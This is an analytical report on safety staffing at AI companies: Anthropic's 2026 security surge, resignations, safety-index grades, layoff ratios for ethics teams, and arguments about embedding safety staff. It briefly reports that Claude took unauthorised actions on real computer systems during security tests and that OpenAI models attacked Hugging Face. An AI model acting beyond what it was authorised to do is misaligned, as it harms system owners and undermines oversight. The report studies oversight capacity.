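Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response to several incidents in which its AI model, Claude, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The post also covers a reorganisation that began months before Anthropic discovered the incidents.

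In early April Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy", and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

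Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 went to security. Reliability can mean keeping a service running, which any software company has to do, and privacy is usually part of responsible AI. Only the security group is comparable with the 8%, and it could have been anywhere from a few dozen people to nearly all 150. Anthropic also gave no number for the researchers.

The move was temporary. Anthropic set "strict exit criteria" for each team to meet before its members returned to their previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer, so most of the 150 were probably back in their old jobs by the time the post came out. Three months on the new work for all 150 would equal about 38 full-time staff for a year.

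Press coverage lost some of this detail. Fortune (2026) gave the right starting month but described all 150 as moving to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) named all three fields but presented the move as happening after the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said the company "is seconding" the engineers to focus primarily on security, which makes a mostly completed transfer sound new. Anthropic's own wording was clear, but it described a spring project in a post about summer incidents, which invited some confusion.

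The dates show that the transfer was not a reaction to the incidents. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also says the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, so that incident may have come before or after the transfer.

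#### What the transfer achieved

Anthropic lists several results of the effort, including fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default. But it acknowledges that the work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The incidents it reported in July happened in an outside tester's environment, where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Any number of engineers securing Anthropic's own systems could hardly have prevented that.

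The same post describes a shortage of checking capacity elsewhere in the company. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems arose faster than the company could fix them. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. This suggests that a company can relieve overstretched safety staff by slowing down the work they have to check, which headcount figures would not show. The freeze did not solve everything, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

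#### A surge and a commitment

A temporary transfer can be a sensible way to improve security. A company can move its own engineers much faster than it can hire specialists, they already know its products, and many of their fixes will last after the transfer ends. Anthropic also paused most new product features, which is better evidence that security can take priority over commercial work than any staffing percentage.

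The three-month loan of engineers left Anthropic free to decide when the work was finished, by criteria it did not publish in the post. A standing commitment would require it to keep a certain level of staff after the urgent work was done. Anthropic wrote that its security "had to scale with the environment rather than operate at a fixed capacity", because it was adding infrastructure so quickly. That is an argument for a permanent security staff that grows with the company, and the loan doesn't show whether Anthropic has one. The company said it was redoubling its efforts after the July incidents, but gave no staff number.

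### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Nolan calls him both a researcher and an engineer, and a *New York Times* article carried by *The Irish Times* calls him a researcher, so he may not have belonged in any count of safety staff.

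Coxon's quoted complaints are about the speed of AI development, whereas Jan Leike said when he left OpenAI in 2024 that his safety team had struggled to get computing power. Coxon told an interviewer that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had increased his concern, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing". Many colleagues seem to have agreed with him, and one wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying."

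The *New York Times* article includes no reply from Anthropic to Coxon. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay arguing that developers must improve AI models more slowly. The essay accepted a good part of Coxon's argument but was not a complete change of position, because the company's August post had already called for coordinated pacing across the industry.

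Other staff spoke out without leaving. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, announced a group to help AI workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those still in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage.

People who leave Anthropic should also be freer to speak than those who left OpenAI before May 2024, when OpenAI could take back former employees' shares if they criticised it. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Silence from former Anthropic staff is therefore slightly better evidence that they are content, although anyone who still owns Anthropic shares has a reason not to reduce their value.

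### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices about twice a year. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and emailed each a 35-question survey, with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies.

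A survey like this could be the best source for comparing staffing, because every company receives the same questions at the same time. But answering is voluntary, and the institute has to assume the answers are true because it cannot verify them.

| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 3: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

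The July 2025 answers come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the December total comes from Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer the survey in July 2025 but did a year later. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer in 2026. Only OpenAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered in both July editions, so changes over that year can be measured for at most two companies.

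In 2026 the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, which had stopped answering, fell from fourth to seventh. Answering is linked to rank partly because of the method, since the survey gives the graders evidence and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. The number of safety staff is not an indicator, so Anthropic's grade does not show that it has more of them than its competitors.

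The index makes one strong statement about staffing, that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is often hard to tell from poor practice, and xAI's decision not to answer makes this harder. Grok's record of producing child abuse images is some reason for suspicion, but the index does not establish that xAI has no such team.

### Counting without the companies' help

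Other estimates, such as Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four developers, do not depend on the companies' cooperation. The 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned would equal 40% of that total. A search of professional profiles would probably miss a transfer that lasted a few months, and it is debatable whether such a count should include one.

Researchers who study the size of the AI safety field sometimes identify the teams behind a developer's published research agendas and estimate the full-time equivalents in each. This works best for technical researchers who publish. It misses people who only sometimes work on safety, who could add up to a lot in a large company, and the estimates can soon be out of date if a developer is hiring fast. Where only part of an organisation's work concerns AI safety, the researcher has to guess the fraction and may guess too high.

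Former employees can supply information that isn't public. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that about 16 of roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI, but he relied on his own idea of who belonged in the group.

Google DeepMind's figures give the best indication of how large the error can be. In 2024, a member of its AGI safety team put the team's size at 30 to 50 people. The top of that range is two thirds higher than the bottom, even though the member presumably knew everyone involved. Adding the roughly 90 people in the AI responsibility team that Google moved out of DeepMind in 2026 would bring the total to 120 to 140, about three to four times the narrow count. The figures are two years apart, so this is only a rough guide to how much the definition of safety staff matters.

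An outside estimate that one developer has 50% more safety staff than another is weak evidence that it has more, because the gap could come from differing definitions of safety staff. A tenfold gap would be much harder to explain that way. Remarks such as Rohin Shah's about DeepMind's slower hiring suggest which developers were expanding faster, but not how many safety staff any of them had.

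## Were safety and ethics staff cut more than other staff in 2022 to 2024?

Comparing a company's safety staff with its other staff avoids some of the problems of comparing companies, because the same definition of safety staff can apply before and after a layoff. It can also help show whether the team closures of 2022 to 2024 happened because companies wanted less safety work or because they were cutting staff of every kind.

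Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts in the technology industry, counted 153,160 of them in 2022, ten times as many as in 2021 (Morris, 2023, *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster*). Fortune (2024) gives the site's total for 2023 as 263,000.

### The ratio

We can compare the cuts by dividing the share of safety staff that a company dismissed by the share of all staff that it dismissed. If a company dismisses 15% of its safety staff and 10% of all staff, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the company cut safety staff at a higher rate than other staff, and a ratio below 1 means a lower rate.

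Firms that study the labour market usually publish the same information in another form, an occupation's share of the layoffs and its share of the workforce. Suppose that *S* of a company's *N* employees work on safety, and that it dismisses *L* people, of whom *s* are safety staff. Then

(*s*/*S*) ÷ (*L*/*N*) = (*s*/*L*) ÷ (*S*/*N*)

so dividing the occupation's share of layoffs by its share of the workforce gives the same ratio.

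A team's ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of all staff dismissed. Twitter cut about half of its 7,500 employees in November 2022, according to Associated Press' *Tech layoffs are piling up* (2023), so no team there could have a ratio above about 2. Microsoft's cut of 10,000 jobs in January 2023 was a little under 5% of its staff, as Reason (2023) reports, so a team there could have a ratio of just over 20. Twitter's META team and the remainder of Microsoft's ethics and society team both lost everyone, but their ratios are about 2 and 20. Ratios therefore tend to look more alarming when a company lays off a small share of its staff.

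### A team of seven

If Microsoft had laid off employees at random, each with an independent 5% chance, the probability of cutting all seven remaining members of the ethics and society team would have been 0.05^7, or less than one in a billion. On that reasoning, somebody must have singled the team out.

Companies cut staff by cancelling projects and closing units, not by picking individuals at random, so the members of a small team tend to lose their jobs together. If Microsoft had picked whole teams at random until it had cut 5% of its staff, any particular team would have had a one in twenty chance of being closed. A large company has hundreds of small teams and would close dozens of them this way, whatever its view of ethics. The real process was presumably somewhere between picking individuals at random and picking teams at random, since managers have reasons for choosing which teams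 to close. The loss of one team is therefore very weak evidence that Microsoft cared less about ethics than about its other work.

Several closures are better evidence than one. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta each closed a small ethics team within about six months. Meta cut 13% of its staff that autumn, so if each company had exactly one such team and cut whole teams at random, the chance of losing all three would be 50% × 5% × 13%, or about one in 300. (This is generous to the critics, because Meta closed its team before the layoffs and kept most of the members.)

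That result depends on the assumption that each company had only one team whose closure would have made the news. Platformer counted three other responsible-AI groups at Microsoft, so it had at least four. The chance that all three companies would lose at least one team rises quickly with the number they had:

| Small safety or ethics teams at each company | Chance that all three lose at least one |
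|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 10 | 30% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is correct. Reporters write about the teams that are disbanded, not the ones that survive.

### Layoffs by occupation

Industry-wide data on who lost their jobs would avoid the bias of starting from newsworthy cases. Several firms have published breakdowns, but none includes a category for trust and safety or AI ethics.

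365 Data Science's *Who Was Affected by the 2022–2023 Tech Layoffs?* found that 27.8% of the people in its sample had worked in human resources and recruitment and 22.1% were software engineers, followed by marketing (7.1%), customer service (4.6%) and public relations, communications and strategy (4.4%). The firm did not publish each occupation's share of the workforce alongside these figures, so they don't show how heavily each was cut relative to its size, although no technology company has a quarter of its staff in human resources, which suggests that group was cut disproportionately. The sample, which Business Standard (2023) reported as 1,157 LinkedIn profiles, was also too small to show whether safety staff were cut more than others. If they made up 1% of the layoffs, the sample would contain about 12 of them, and chance could easily make that 6 or 18.

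Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from public sources, found that software engineers were 14% of employees at technology companies but nearly 20% of the people laid off in 2023, a ratio of about 1.4, according to Business Insider. Recruiters and human resources staff had been over-represented in earlier layoffs, which makes sense for companies that had stopped hiring. In an earlier Revelio sample of 17,000 people who had lost their jobs since March 2022, recruiters were the most at risk, UNLEASH reports.

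These figures are a useful comparison. If engineers, whom the industry prizes, had a ratio of 1.4, the same ratio for safety staff would be little evidence of special hostility toward them. But Revelio's sources have weaknesses. According to Dice, the 2023 figures combine Layoffs.fyi, which relies on public contributions, with Parachute List. People who are good at job-hunting, such as recruiters, are probably more likely to appear in such lists.

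Another method is to use the notices of large layoffs that American employers have to send the authorities, some of which list job titles. Talley and Zhang (2023), in *Data Scientists at Meta Mostly Unaffected in 2022 Q4 layoffs*, checked Meta's notices for California, which cover 2,746 of the 11,000 jobs it cut in late 2022. They found 16 data scientists, but 120 jobs with "data" or "analyst" anywhere in the title.

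Researchers could run the same search for titles such as "trust and safety specialist" or "content policy manager". It would count real dismissals and would not depend on who chose to join a list. It would miss an engineer who worked full time on abuse detection under the title "software engineer". Calculating the share laid off would also require the number of people who held each title before the layoff, which companies do not have to disclose.

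### The press surveys of spring 2023

On 29 March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others had reduced their responsible-AI teams. Bove noted that other publications had already reported many of the cases. Earlier coverage had mostly overlooked Amazon's dismissal the week before of the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service. The *Financial Times* also reported that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible-AI jobs. Google called the claims inaccurate and said it was still investing in these teams.

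In April, Duffy's CNN article *‘It’s an especially bad time’* covered Twitter, Twitch, Microsoft and Meta. CNBC published a similar article in May. These articles mostly describe the same few teams, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend.

Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* reports that the *Financial Times* put the number of affected AI ethics staff "in the dozens", a small fraction of the tens of thousands who lost their jobs. Few people did this work in the first place, so the small fraction doesn't show whether they were cut more than other staff. That depends on how many a proportional cut would have taken.

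The five companies named in that article (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter) had cut about 55,000 jobs in total. Only Microsoft has a usable count of responsible-AI staff, nearly 350 in a workforce of at least 200,000, or about 0.17%. If the other companies had the same share, a proportional cut would have removed about 95 responsible-AI staff, or about 35 if only Microsoft's 129 full-time staff are counted. The reported "dozens" could mean from 24 to 99 people, which is between 0.25 and 2.8 times the number a proportional cut would have removed.

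This is a crude estimate, and Microsoft may have had more or fewer such people than its competitors, but the range extends well above and below 1. The survey showed that companies had cut AI ethics staff, but it could not show that they had cut them more than other staff.

### Where both numbers exist

Only a handful of cases have a figure for the safety group and one for the whole company.

| Group | Share of group lost | Share of company lost | Ratio |
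|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, META team, November 2022 | 100% | about 50% | 2 |
| X, all trust and safety staff, from October 2022 | about a third | about 80% | 0.4 |
| X, safety engineers, from October 2022 | 80% | about 80% | 1 |
| Microsoft, ethics and society team, 2023 | 100% | just under 5% | over 20 |
| Microsoft, all responsible-AI staff, 2023 | at least 2% | just under 5% | at least 0.4 |
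| YouTube, hate-speech and misinformation policy experts, 2023 | 4 of 10 | about 6% (all of Google) | about 7 |
| Google's Jigsaw unit, 2023 | at least a third | about 6% (all of Google) | at least 5 |

The two Microsoft rows describe the same seven dismissals. They give the highest ratio in the table when measured against the team, and one of the lowest when measured against everyone Microsoft counted as working on responsible AI. The second ratio is a minimum, because Microsoft did not say whether the same layoffs included any of the other 350 or so. The first row is more useful for judging whether Microsoft preserved the team's particular skills, and the second for judging whether its responsible-AI staff as a whole fared worse than, say, its sales staff.

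The YouTube figures come from *The New York Times*, as relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that calls moderators "censorship teams". YouTube cut two of its five experts on hate speech and harassment policy and two of its five on misinformation. Another *New York Times* article, carried by the Social Science Research Council, quotes an insider as saying that the cuts left only one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. The two accounts conflict unless that person led the work and the other two remaining experts assisted. Either way, YouTube cut a far larger share of its policy experts than Google cut of its employees in general.

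At a rate of 6%, a team of five would lose two or more members by chance about 3% of the time, which is low but far above one in a billion. The same caution about whole teams applies here, because the ten experts probably worked closely together and may have shared a manager.

Jigsaw, which develops tools against online abuse and other threats, lost at least a third of its staff, according to PYMNTS (2023). These high ratios all come from small groups. Google has not published total losses for its trust and safety staff, a much larger group. In early 2024 it cut under 4% of one trust and safety group. That cut was in a different round from the 6%, so the two can't be used to calculate a ratio, but it suggests that what happened to YouTube's ten policy experts was not typical of the whole organisation.

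### The Free Press study

In *Big Tech Backslide* (7 December 2023), the American advocacy group Free Press tried to describe the cuts at Meta, Twitter and YouTube. The report, by the group's senior counsel, Nora Benavidez, covers November 2022 to November 2023, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*.

Free Press (2023) compiled a year's events, including changes to the platforms' rules, layoffs, and decisions to let banned accounts return. It reported 17 removed policies and more than 40,000 layoffs of employees and contractors, "with many of those job losses occurring on trust and safety teams".

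The finding on the 17 policies is stronger, because anyone can compare the old rules with the new ones. The layoffs figure has several problems, the most serious being that the 40,000 covers all staff at the companies, not just safety staff. The summary describes the safety jobs lost only as "many", which could mean 2,000 or 15,000, so safety staff's share of the layoffs can't be calculated.

The total also varied between versions of the testimony. *Testimony of Nora Benavidez* (2023), written evidence to Canada's House of Commons on the day of publication, gives "nearly 41,000 employees", while the spoken version recorded by openparliament.ca gives nearly 40,000. The differences are small, but "employees" seems to include at least some contractors, because a footnote to the written version mentions that Google had also laid off contractors from Accenture and Cognizant who worked on services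 for YouTube. The press release correctly states that the total includes people who were not employees.

The 40,000 total also cannot consist only of people who worked on the three platforms. Twitter started with about 7,500 employees, so an 80% cut would be 6,000 jobs. Meta's autumn layoffs add 11,000. Even with Meta's further cuts in 2023, it is hard to reach 40,000 without including most of the 12,000 jobs that Alphabet, Google's parent company, cut across all its businesses. Many of the people in those jobs sold advertising or worked on cloud computing and had nothing to do with YouTube.

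The study's conclusion could still be true. Free Press campaigns for stricter moderation and had been urging advertisers to leave Twitter, so it had reason to present the numbers starkly, but it was open about its aims. Its report is a good record of how the platforms' rules changed, but it adds almost no evidence beyond the press reports it compiles that safety staff lost more jobs than others.

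### TikTok and the argument from automation

Free Press followed up in April 2024, when more than 200 organisations, researchers and journalists asked 12 technology companies to do more to protect that year's elections, including by adding enforcement staff. Free Press's report, *Democracy Deferred* (Benavidez and González, 2024), states that eight companies answered and none committed to enlarging its trust and safety teams. Of the eight, only TikTok did not promise to hold prominent accounts to the same rules as everybody else.

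TikTok was not among the three companies whose layoffs Free Press added up, and its answer is not evidence of a cut. A company may decline to hire because it already has enough people. But TikTok has since cut moderation jobs, saying that automated systems now do much of the work. If software can replace moderators, a high ratio may not mean that users are less protected. A company that dismisses a fifth of its moderators and a twentieth of its other staff has a ratio of 4, but it may be protecting its users as well as before. YouTube's answer to the letter also cited automatic flagging, along with reports from users.

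Companies often defend cuts to moderators by citing the share of removed posts that software found. That share is poor evidence because it rises when moderators leave, even if the software gets no better. For example, if software removes 80 posts for every 20 that moderators remove, and layoffs reduce the 20 to 5, the automated share rises from 80% to 94% while 15 posts that moderators would have removed stay online. Better evidence would be an estimate of how much forbidden material users still see, made the same way before and after the cuts and separately for each language.

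### Contractors, and the growth before 2022

Most of the figures above exclude contractors, so moderators who lose their jobs when a platform ends a vendor's contract are not counted in either half of the ratio.

In early 2023, a Meta spokesperson said that 15,000 of the more than 40,000 people working on safety and security were content reviewers, according to Recruiting News Network. That figure is hard to reconcile with the "tens of thousands" of reviewers Meta later reported to the Senate. Around early 2023, the outsourcing firm Sama also stopped reviewing content for Meta, which eliminated about 200 jobs. The Sama workers would not have been among the 11,000 employees Meta had dismissed the previous autumn.

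Counting contractors can change the answer. For example, a platform with 1,000 trust and safety employees and 9,000 contract moderators might dismiss 10% of its employees in every department and also end contracts covering 2,000 moderators. Safety employees would be cut at the same rate as other employees, but the platform would lose 21% of its safety workers once contractors are counted. A fair comparison would also need the losses among its other contractors, such as call-centre workers and cleaners, which companies rarely publish.

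The comparison also depends on its starting date. Duffy describes technology firms building up their teams for election safety, misinformation and extremism after the American election of 2016, when their effect on politics came under scrutiny. Meta's safety and security total quadrupled in six years, so a cut of a quarter would still have left three times as many people as in 2016. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that the industry's investment in moderation was probably highest between Donald Trump's first election and the start of Joe Biden's presidency. If so, the ratio measures a decline from a peak.

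Other departments had grown too. According to Sherwood News, the workforce rose in 2022 by 17% at Alphabet, 19% at Meta and 20% at Microsoft. After the first big layoffs, Alphabet was still about 10% larger than a year earlier, Microsoft about 14% and Meta about 3%. Recent hires were the most exposed, since Revelio Labs found that people who lost their jobs had been with their company for only a year on average. A department with many recent hires would therefore tend to lose a larger share of its staff than other departments, even if its work played no part in the decision. The fairest comparison would be between safety staff and other employees hired in the same year.

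Finally, the ratio leaves out attrition. If departing members are not replaced, a safety team can lose a third of its staff and still have a ratio of zero. PYMNTS reports that job advertisements on Indeed mentioning "trust and safety" fell by 70% in the year to early 2023, but companies were hiring less in general, so this figure also needs to be compared with the fall in all job advertisements.

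### Trust and safety, responsible AI, AGI safety

There is reasonable evidence that small groups of trust and safety specialists were cut more than other staff, but no good evidence that trust and safety staff as a whole were. YouTube's policy experts were cut much more heavily than Google employees overall. At X, trust and safety staff were cut at a much lower rate than the company as a whole, and safety engineers at the same rate. Motyl and Ellingson (2024), in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, write that social media companies laid off "thousands" of experts on abuse and harmful content in 2023. That is plausible given how many people the companies employed, but safety staff could still have been cut at a higher or lower rate than other staff. Meta has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

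Companies closed central responsible-AI teams more often than one would expect if they had treated them like other small teams, unless they had many more such teams than outsiders know about. This is the strongest evidence that safety and ethics staff were cut at a higher rate than other staff, though it rests on perhaps five closures. It doesn't show that responsible-AI staff as a whole were cut more, since Microsoft and Meta kept many members of the closed teams and Microsoft's total responsible-AI headcount later grew. Google, Amazon and Meta have not published comparable totals for the period, so the question can't be answered for them.

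This test doesn't work for AGI safety researchers, because the developers that employed most of them were expanding and had no general layoff to compare with. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by more than a third in 2023 while its parent company was cutting 6% of its staff. OpenAI's group of about 30 lost almost half its members in 2024, mostly to resignation. The right comparison is with the rate at which OpenAI's other researchers resigned over the same months. If a fifth of them left, the safety group lost people more than twice as fast, and if 2% did, more than twenty times as fast.

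## Moving safety staff into product and research teams: the argument and the evidence

Twitter dismissed its ethics team, but the other companies moved most members of the teams they closed into other jobs. Each said the work would go better that way:

- Microsoft (ethics and society, 2022 to 2023): product teams would take on the team's skills and duties, which would spread good practice more widely.
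- Meta (Responsible AI, 2023): the staff would be closer to the development of its main products.
- Google (Responsible Innovation, 2024): trust and safety could extend the team's work across the company.
- OpenAI (safety teams, 2026): safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

These reasons sound alike, but only Microsoft and Meta embedded specialists in groups that build products. Google and OpenAI kept theirs in safety units under new managers, so the arguments about embedding apply only partly to those two companies.

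### The argument for embedding

Changing a product takes more time and money as its launch approaches. A designer can drop an idea in an afternoon, but once a company has trained a model and announced a release date, acting on the same objection may take months. A safety specialist on the team can object while the project is still an idea, before anybody has much reason to resist, whereas a central reviewer tends to hear about it when its managers want approval.

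The colleague will also know more about the product, including what data the model learned from and which fixes would break other features. People inside the Gemini teams, for example, are better placed to overcome the difficulty Rohin Shah's researchers had getting safety work into the model.

A small office can also examine only so much. Google's Responsible Innovation team had roughly 30 members and completed about one review per member every three weeks. A thousand engineers who can spot the most common problems would probably find more of them than 30 specialists would, even if each engineer were far less skilled.

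A separate safety office can write an excellent memo that nobody acts on, as Microsoft's ethics researchers may have done with Bing Image Creator. Other staff can also use the office as an excuse to treat safety as someone else's job. An embedded engineer can often change the product without persuading another department. Most of the closed teams could only advise, so their companies could argue that they lost little by closing them.

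### The objection

An embedded specialist's manager influences her pay, promotion and next project, and the company judges that manager largely on whether products ship. This can discourage her from raising concerns without anyone telling her to keep quiet. Even when she is right to delay a launch, her colleagues will see the delay but not the harm it prevented.

Embedding can also hide problems that cross products. Suppose a company uses one model in 20 products, and each product team normally gets one report a month of a worrying behaviour. A fault in the model doubles the rate to about two. If reports arrive independently, a single team would get two or more by chance in about a quarter of normal months, so it has little reason to investigate. A central team would see about 40 reports instead of the expected 20, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 months. Embedded staff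 could pool their reports, but at least one person would have to do the central work of collecting and comparing them.

Because embedded staff are harder to count, the move can also hide losses. Suppose a company moves 30 full-time specialists into product teams, 10 of them resign within a year, and the rest spend a third of their time on safety. Its safety staff has fallen from 30 full-time equivalents to fewer than 7, yet it can truthfully say it dismissed nobody.

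### What practitioners report

Interviews support the claim about timing. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom did ethics work at technology companies. Interviewees described good results when product teams consulted them at the idea stage, and last-minute scrambles when teams waited until they had trained the model. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners who compared several ideas for AI products side by side rejected some of them mainly on ethical grounds. But a company can get early advice without embedding anyone by requiring an early review, which several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted from executives.

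Evidence on access to information also favours embedding. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Those whose teams sat inside product or engineering groups learned more about upcoming products and could plan their work around the riskiest. A member of an unattached team said the team had managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work with.

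Knowing about a product did not give people power over it. One applied scientist, who had come in to reduce the risks of a high-priority launch, recalled being told that release was three months away and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Interviewees could describe in detail how they measured problems, but often knew little about how product teams made decisions. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a launch, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. A company could therefore embed many people who write accurate reports and still change few products. Some interviewees thought this division of labour was right, since product managers also have to weigh cost and usefulness.

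Ethics staff had a stronger position where the company required a responsible-AI review before release, alongside its privacy and security reviews. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, some had started with an optional review, chased product teams to take part, and later made it compulsory with executives' support. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance. An outside check can thus make a team more careful, which advocates of embedding tend to overlook.

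*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* describes an earlier period, based on 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019. Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's META team, was one of its four authors. Fourteen interviewees worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered for them outside their official jobs. Those in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, which may have nothing to do with whether a system is fair. Spreading the work across teams without a central one is close to how the field began, and most of the people doing it then hoped for compulsory reviews before release. At a later workshop, several groups asked for the power to veto an AI system, with no other consideration able to override the veto.

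Practice has improved since then. Deng and colleagues found that in studies from 2023 onwards, some developers tested for bias out of habit, especially if their employers helped them learn the tools. This is good evidence that product teams can do part of the work. But companies were also introducing compulsory checklists and oversight boards during those years, so the improvement can't all be due to embedding.

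#### Everyone's job

The evidence gives less support to the claim that embedding makes more people responsible. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined 25 interviews with a survey of more than 300 people in product management. A sense that responsibility was spread thinly held people back, while some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed. That is the largest of several figures, and a survey cannot easily show whether committed leaders change behaviour or careful managers are more likely to notice them. Still, the study suggests that telling everyone safety is their job achieves little unless somebody senior insists on it.

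A director at a large technology company made the argument for embedding to Ali and colleagues. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because a small team could not audit every product and each product team had its own standards. He also said ethical problems rarely came up, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about their employers' responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but the result fits both sides' complaints. A central team can't influence product managers who have never heard of it, and those managers have no specialists to ask for help.

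Central teams also meet resistance from people who know about them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers set out to help a technology organisation improve its responsible-AI procedures. After following three meetings of its governance team and eight of its project teams, they concluded that the procedures mattered less than the staff's reluctance to use them. The study covers one organisation, but a central team would find the attitude in its title hard to change from outside.

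#### Skills and contacts

Embedding safety staff in product teams spreads responsibility faster than skill. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the expertise to do them well. Some developers tried to stop a model from discriminating by sex by deleting that column from the data, even though other data can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Specialists who move into product teams can correct such mistakes, but two dozen specialists are too few for hundreds of teams.

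Reorganisations also break the relationships the work depends on. In *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of how AI product teams consider disabled users, a design manager found an in-house expert who could help, but lost the contact when the expert's group went through a reorganisation and layoffs. A safety analyst said it would have been easier a year earlier to name somebody to ask. An intern told Ali and colleagues about having three bosses in three months. Embedding staff doesn't prevent these disruptions, because companies reorganise product teams too. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of people who attack AI systems to find their faults, also found that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities affected how well the work went.

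This evidence is clearly biased, because most of the interviewees do ethics work and have reasons to want more authority. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used a controlled experiment. None of the studies discussed here compared the harm products did before and after a company closed a central team. They also contain little about AGI safety researchers, so applying their findings to OpenAI's teams involves some guesswork.

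### Two space shuttle accidents

Engineers in other fields have argued about independent safety staff for much longer, sometimes after fatal accidents. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission on the accident found that two centres of NASA, the American space agency, had placed their safety offices under the organisations those offices were supposed to check. It also found a misleading headcount. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20, but one of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent 10%, together about a third of one post. On a call the night before launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against flying in the cold. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call.

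NASA then created a safety office at headquarters. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing another seven people. The investigating board concluded that the new office had not met the commission's intent, because its head lacked direct authority and safety staff still depended on NASA's programmes and centres for funding. Safety representatives had attended the meetings about the foam that struck Columbia's wing, but they accepted the analysis without challenging it. The board recommended an independent technical authority funded by headquarters. It would decide whether the shuttle programme could depart from technical requirements, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

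These findings are more about whom safety staff report to than where they sit. Columbia's safety representatives attended the meetings, and their presence did not help. A specialist who works in a product team but gets her pay and budget from elsewhere would satisfy the board's main concern, but a central team whose head is responsible for the launch schedule would not.

The inquiries are limited as evidence because they explain two disasters without comparing them with programmes that had equally dependent safety staff but no accident. Shuttle launches were also rare and had a clear moment of decision, whereas AI companies change their products constantly. An authority that had to approve every change would either slow them down a great deal or approve most changes without a close look.

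### Risk officers in banks

In a 2013 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its best-paid executives, and if its board's risk committee met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets.

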